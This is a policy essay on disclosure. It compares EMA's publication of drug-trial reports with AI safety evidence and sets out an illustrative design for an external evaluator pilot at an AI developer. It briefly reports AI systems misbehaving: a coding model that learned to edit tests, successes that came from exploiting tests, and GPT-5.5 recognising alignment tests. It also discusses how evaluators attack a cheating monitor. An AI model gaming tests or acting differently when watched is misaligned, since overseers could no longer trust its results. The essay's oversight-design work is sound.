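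A company can read a competitor's report without harming the competitor. It might learn how to write a better report, or avoid repeating a failed trial, which would also spare patients. Companies most feared that someone would use a copied report to get a drug approved, but they did not persuade the court that this risk justified secrecy.

EMA gives companies some protection by requiring anyone who downloads a report to agree not to use it commercially or to support an application to a regulator anywhere in the world. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk point out that these terms bind only the first user, and that EMA has historically declined to tell companies who its users are. A company might therefore be harmed and never be able to prove it. Watermarks on the pages help a little, because another regulator would see them if a competitor submitted a copied report.

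We can't infer much about the companies' costs from their continued cooperation either. They complied with Policy 0070 in all 54 applications, but they wanted to sell their medicines in Europe and might have accepted high costs to do so. The suspension might provide better evidence, because researchers could compare medicines whose reports EMA published with similar ones left in the backlog, and see whether competitors developed rival drugs sooner after publication. This could take years, because drugs take so long to develop.

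For now, the European experience is good evidence that companies claim more confidentiality than they can justify, but much weaker evidence that disclosure does not harm them.

### Why AI companies could lose more

Drug companies have legal protections that still work after publication. A patent stops competitors from selling the same drug even if they know how to make it. Data exclusivity stops competitors from using a company's trial results without its consent to get a copy approved, even if the results are public. In the EU, this protection generally lasts eight years. After that, a competitor still needs a regulator's permission to sell its version.

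AI developers rely much more on secrecy. If a developer publishes a cheaper way to train a model, competitors may be able to use it in their next training run. No regulator would ask them where they got the idea, so a watermark or a promise not to use the information commercially would be very hard to enforce. Patenting the method would require the developer to describe it publicly, and the developer might struggle to tell whether a competitor was using it.

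On the other hand, AI secrets often lose their value sooner than drug companies' secrets do, because developers replace their models within months, while a drug can earn money for many years. Delaying disclosure by six months or a year could therefore protect an AI company from much of the harm.

The risk also depends on the kind of evidence the company publishes. The table compares evidence about an AI model with the closest equivalent for a medicine.

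| AI evidence | Closest equivalent for a medicine | How well the comparison works |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan, pass mark and results | Trial protocol, statistical plan and results | Well, once the model is public, except for test questions the company wants to reuse |
| Details of how a monitor detects cheating | Detailed laboratory methods, which EMA has let companies redact | Only partly, because these details could also help someone evade the monitor |
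| Plans for the next model | Plans for future development, which EMA has let companies redact | Well |
| Transcripts of real users' conversations | Accounts of individual patients | Well for privacy, but transcripts may also reveal how the model works |
| Reward design and training records | Manufacturing files | Poorly, because Policy 0070 does not require companies to publish their manufacturing files |

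The last row limits what AI companies and their critics can conclude from EMA's figures. Only about one page in 10,000 contained an accepted commercial redaction, but the reports covered how drugs affected patients, not how to make them. An AI developer would probably have good reasons to redact much more from a training record. The figures are a better guide for a report on safety tests, and a developer that wanted to redact half the pages of one should have to explain why its tests need so much more secrecy than a drug trial.

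EMA also has a power that organisers of AI pilots lack. A company can't sell a medicine throughout the EU without going through the agency, so it has a strong reason to accept the agency's redaction decisions. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, and a developer that dislikes a voluntary pilot's terms can decline, as every company except Janssen did when the FDA asked.

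## A worked design for a pilot

The pilot described here is an illustration. No company has agreed to these terms, and every figure for the pilot itself is invented. The developer whose coding model learned to edit tests lets six outside evaluators work in its offices for six months, on terms that combine parts of four real documents:

- METR's proposals of October 2026 on the risk of losing control of AI. METR would study a developer's internal incidents and whether training hides worse behaviour, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research.
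- AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR contributed to it.
- OpenAI's playbook of May 2026, on how to design a test and report the result.
- OpenAI's principles of September 2026, on what outside assessors should examine and how.

### A question that six months can answer

The pilot tests whether outside evaluators find serious safety failures that the developer's own staff missed. A failure is serious if it could let a model do significant harm without anyone noticing, or if it makes one of the developer's published safety claims false. Six people could not establish in six months whether the model is safe, although the public would probably rather know that.

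Before the evaluators arrive, the developer gives a neutral arbiter a sealed list of every failure its staff know about. The list shows which of the evaluators' findings staff had missed, and it prevents the developer from falsely claiming that it already knew about an embarrassing one. The arbiter also has an engineer plant four faults in the evaluators' copies of the training records. If the evaluators find nothing new, how many of the planted faults they caught will help show whether there was little to find or they were not good at finding it.

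The four documents conflict most over who chooses what to investigate. OpenAI's September principles call for clearly defined assessments that both sides agree on, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants each safety claim to be specific and testable against evidence. Specific claims make a report easier to check, but nobody can write a claim about a failure they haven't thought of. METR instead proposes a broad survey in its alignment proposal.

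In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that there is much to verify yet. She points out that companies don't make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

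The evaluators spend three months testing two agreed claims: that the repair to the coding model's training worked, and that the monitor catches at least 85% of cheating. They spend the other three months searching one large training run for anything that worries them, and they may follow a problem into two other runs. A pilot limited to agreed claims would be more predictable for the developer, but it would mostly find the kinds of failure that staff already look for.

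The pilot leaves out METR's question about how fast AI is speeding up research, because the evidence is so hard to publish. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in their report, saying the removed evidence could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Leaving the question out makes the pilot easier to agree on, but means the pilot will add nothing to a debate that many researchers consider urgent.

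Six people working for six months would provide about 750 working days. METR has acknowledged that fully investigating a single misbehaviour incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A six-week visit, like the one Transluce has planned at OpenAI, would cost much less, but it would probably end before engineers finished their repairs, so the evaluators could not check them.

### What the evaluators see, and who else sees it

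METR's proposals and OpenAI's principles also differ on access. According to Mother Jones, METR wants access comparable to an employee's, including the company's simulation tools. OpenAI offers "proportionate" access within legal, security and intellectual property limits, which leaves the company largely free to decide what is proportionate.

AEF-1 doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it sets a minimum standard rather than describing ideal access. The pilot starts from METR's standard and requires the developer to justify each exception.

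| Evidence | What the evaluators can do | Who else gets the full finding | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from the chosen run | Run their own tests on the developer's computers | Board committee | Methods, results and margins of error |
| Training transcripts | Search all of them | Board committee | Edited examples, with each cut marked |
| Scoring programs and training code | Read and run them | Board committee | A description of any flaw and the repair |
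| Incident records and related staff messages | Read them | Board committee; government testers if the incident is serious | A dated summary without names |
| Monitoring system | Attack a copy of it | Board committee and government testers | Detection rates now; ways of evading it after the repair |
| Safety case | Read the argument and the files behind it | Board committee and government testers | The argument, with each cut marked |
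| Model architecture | Ask safety questions, which the developer must answer some other way | Board committee | Whether the missing detail affected a conclusion |
| Customer data and legal advice | Nothing | Nobody | A note that the evaluators did not see it |

The board committee gets every finding in full because it can delay a release. Government testers get less, partly to limit how many people know the developer's secrets and partly because staff may write less candidly if they expect an official to read every record. The drawback is that officials depend on the evaluators and the developer to recognise a serious incident.

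A more limited pilot would give evaluators only the finished model and a summary of its training. This would put far fewer secrets at risk, but the evaluators could not check how the engineers had fixed problems in the training.

When testing the monitor, the evaluators follow OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). They report which claim each test is meant to support, exactly which system they tested, how much effort and computing power they allowed, how they tried to draw out the behaviour, and how they checked that the score was valid.

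These details can greatly change the result. In one British government test of hacking skills, performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An evaluator who gives an attacking model too few attempts could therefore make a weak monitor look strong. Checking for cheating also matters. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could handle fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once METR discounted successes that came from exploiting the test.

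However, OpenAI says in a footnote that its playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, the focus of much of this pilot. For the open-ended search, the evaluators therefore publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other researchers can disagree with their interpretation.

### Interviews, money and security

Any employee may speak to the evaluators without telling a manager. The developer promises in writing not to punish anyone for doing so and gives staff a short list of subjects they may not discuss, such as customers and legal advice. Limiting these conversations to a list of approved staff, as in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, would protect secrets better but might leave out the people who know about a problem. The evaluators may publish what they hear only if they can confirm it from the records or the developer attests to it, as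 under Apollo's terms.

A foundation pays the evaluators' salaries, about $1.5 million in total, and the developer provides computers and office space. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that payment never depends on the results. Payment from developers lets smaller evaluators take part, but makes them somewhat less independent.

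METR, which takes no such payment, announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors can evidently support this kind of work on a large scale, but they may not support every competent evaluator. They also have their own views about AI, so the pilot's final report names the donors.

The evaluators use the developer's machines and take no files away, because evaluators can be targets too. METR reported that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

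Because evaluators work on the developer's machines, the developer could see which files they open. To prevent this, the logs go to a security officer chosen by the arbiter, and the officer shows the developer an entry only if it suggests a leak. Having one of the developer's employees accompany the evaluators would be simpler, but other staff might then be less frank. Evaluators who have read training code wait three months before working at another developer, which reduces the number of experts available for other pilots.

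### Publication, refusals and disputes

The evaluators write up each finding as soon as they are confident in it, without waiting for the final report. Each one follows the same timetable:

1. On day 0 the developer receives the draft.
2. By day 14 it marks the passages it wants removed and gives a specific reason for each: a trade secret, security, privacy or hazardous information.
3. By day 21 the evaluators accept or dispute each redaction.
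4. By day 35 the arbiter settles the disputes.
5. By day 45 the evaluators publish. If an attacker could use the finding, they wait until the developer has fixed the flaw or until day 90, whichever comes first. If the flaw is still open on day 90, they leave out anything that would help someone exploit it.

Some repairs take more than 90 days, so an open-ended delay would suit engineers better, but the hardest problems might then stay secret the longest. The deadline can force a report before a flaw is fixed, and even a vague report can help attackers find it.

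The developer cannot block a finding, just as Anthropic cannot block METR's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR can also describe the nature of each removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. The pilot's evaluators have the same right.

Redactions also expire after a year unless the developer gives a new reason to renew them. As a precedent, one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Permanent redactions would avoid the work of a review, but they would protect a training method long after competitors had lost interest in it.

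Every month, the evaluators publish a log of the access requests the developer refused. Each entry gives the date, the kind of material, the reason for the refusal and what the evaluators cannot establish as a result. For example, they might write that they asked to see how the scoring program weighs speed against accuracy, that the developer called this a trade secret, and that they therefore can't rule out a new incentive to cheat.

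Waiting until the final report, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI, would spare the company monthly criticism, but nobody outside could object to a refusal while there was still time to reverse it. The developer must write permission for the log into the contract. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts classed the agreement's own terms as confidential, so testers bound by them might not have been free to explain what limited their work. At the end of the pilot, the evaluators describe their working conditions using AEF-1.

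The arbiter is a panel of three. The developer picks one member, the evaluators pick another, and those two choose a chair with experience in trade secret disputes. The panel reads the disputed passage in confidence, and its decision is binding. The developer's board committee could decide instead without showing the secrets to anyone else, but it would be less neutral. A court would be more independent, but it might take longer than the whole pilot.

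Binding arbitration is probably the term a real developer would resist most, because an outside panel could order it to release something it considers valuable. A weaker version would let the developer overrule the panel, as long as the evaluators could publish that it had done so.

### Setting the criteria before the trial

AI companies could copy how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) piloted its new inspection scheme in 1999. Officials had previously graded each nuclear plant periodically in a few broad categories, and critics complained that the grades were subjective. In the new scheme, utilities reported figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors rated each problem by how much it raised the risk of an accident. The NRC sorted the results into four colours, from green for the least serious to red for the most.

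The trial covered nine plants with 13 reactors and lasted six months, from the end of May to the end of November. The NRC's staff wrote the success criteria before the trial started. The criteria included whether utilities could report the figures accurately and on time, whether inspectors could finish their work with the planned staff, and whether the NRC could rate problems promptly and consistently. The panel that reviewed the results included NRC managers, people from the industry, a state official and a critic from the Union of Concerned Scientists.

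The trial met most but not all of the criteria. For example, utilities made mistakes in some figures, and some problems took too long to rate. The NRC made changes and extended the scheme to nearly all American plants in April 2000, with another review planned after the first year. Because the criteria were already in writing, the agency could not simply drop the ones it had missed.

The criteria mostly tested whether people could operate the scheme, but a scheme can run smoothly and still miss a hidden danger. Davis-Besse, for example, later got good marks under the new scheme despite its corroded reactor lid. The planted faults in the AI pilot are meant to reduce this problem by testing whether the evaluators can find something nobody has pointed out to them.

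### One set of results, counted two ways

The arbiter publishes the definitions of six measures before the pilot starts:

- **Access granted** is the share of requests that the developer grants in full within a week. Beforehand, the evaluators may mark up to ten requests as essential.
- **Findings redacted** is the share of findings that lose any evidence before publication.
- **Days to publication** runs from the day the developer receives a draft, so a slow review counts against it.
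- **New failures** are genuine failures that were not on the sealed list. Planted faults don't count.
- **Fixes made** is the share of new failures that the developer says it has fixed. The evaluators separately record how many fixes they have confirmed.
- **Leaks** are confirmed cases in which confidential material reached someone outside the pilot.

Suppose the pilot ends with these results.

| Measure | Headline result | The same results, counted another way |
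|---|---|---|
| Access granted | 54 of 60 requests, or 90% | 6 of the 10 essential requests, or 60% |
| Findings redacted | 2 of 14, or 14% | Both serious new failures lost key evidence |
| Days to publication | Median of 38 | 90 for each of the serious new failures |
| New failures | 5, of which 2 were serious | Perhaps another 5 that neither group found |
| Fixes made | 4 of 5, or 80% | The evaluators confirmed 2, and one serious failure remains |
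| Leaks | None known | Too few evaluators to rule out a high leak rate |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had granted 90% of requests and fixed 80% of the new failures, even though it had refused four of the ten most important requests and the public could not properly assess either of the serious failures.

Counting redactions is especially misleading. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. METR read them in full and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers can't tell from the count whether those passages mattered. METR's statements about the redactions are more useful because they address how the redactions affect its conclusions. In a review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) also assessed the company's redaction decisions against four criteria, including their scope. The pilot's evaluators should make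 the same kind of assessment and publish it next to the count.

The number of new failures is also hard to interpret, because a high number could mean either that the evaluators are good or that the developer's staff are careless. The sealed list allows a rough estimate of how many failures both groups missed. Staff had listed 18 failures in the records that the evaluators searched. The evaluators found 14 failures, including 9 of the 18 on the list, or half of those that staff knew about. If they also found half of all the failures, the total is about 28. The two groups together found 23, so both missed about 5.

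Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. Here they probably are not, because both groups tend to find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones. The number of missed failures is therefore probably higher than 5.

To report on fixes, the developer should publish a reply to every finding. OpenAI did something similar when outside experts reviewed its tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had not adopted the others. Such replies would show the public whether the developer was still working on the last serious failure or had decided to accept it.

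### What one pilot cannot show

A developer that accepts these terms probably expects to do well. As with the FDA's single volunteer, even a very successful pilot would provide little evidence about the companies that refuse to take part.

Six months at one company is also too short to learn much about rare events. If a dangerous failure occurs in one training run out of 20, a pilot that studies one run has a 95% chance of missing it. The pilot would provide just as little evidence about leaks. Even if each of the six evaluators had a 39% chance of leaking something, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. A company worried about leaks will need to see many more visits before it can be reassured, and a rival might use a leaked method for months before anyone noticed.

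People also change their behaviour when someone is watching. Engineers may keep better logs during the pilot, or move awkward conversations from writing to phone calls. The evaluators can partly avoid this by studying records made before the developer announced the pilot, and using hashes to check that nobody has altered them since.

Models may also change their behaviour. Apollo Research once told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison cases. The pilot's evaluators should therefore give more weight to transcripts of ordinary work than to tests they design themselves.

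The pilot also cannot show that outsiders were necessary. Six additional employees with 750 working days might have found the same five failures. The developer could test this by giving the same records to an internal team of the same size, though this would roughly double the salary bill. Even if the internal team did as well, the public would have more reason to believe outsiders.

### When to extend, change or end it

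The contract sets the decision rule before the pilot begins:

- Extend the pilot for a year if the evaluators find a serious new failure or at least three of the four planted faults, the developer grants at least eight of the ten essential requests, every finding appears within 90 days, and nothing important leaks.
- Change the terms and run another three months if the evaluators search well but access or publication falls short. If they find fewer than three planted faults and nothing serious, change the team or its methods.
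- End the pilot if the developer blocks a finding, if it punishes an employee for talking to the evaluators, or if a serious leak occurs that better security could not have prevented.

The board committee applies the rule within 30 days and publishes its reasons. The arbiter publishes a separate opinion, so the committee can't quietly reinterpret the criteria. The developer may withdraw at any time, but the evaluators then announce the withdrawal and publish their completed findings, subject to the usual redactions. Some developers might refuse to join unless they can leave silently, an option METR offered in early 2026.

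In this case the evaluators found two serious new failures and three of the four planted faults, and every finding appeared within 90 days. But the developer granted only six of the ten essential requests, so the rule extends the pilot by three months on different terms. The developer would have to grant at least two of the four refused requests, or convince the arbiter that it had answered the underlying safety questions another way. The evaluators would spend part of the extra time checking the two fixes they had not confirmed and finding out why one serious failure was still there.
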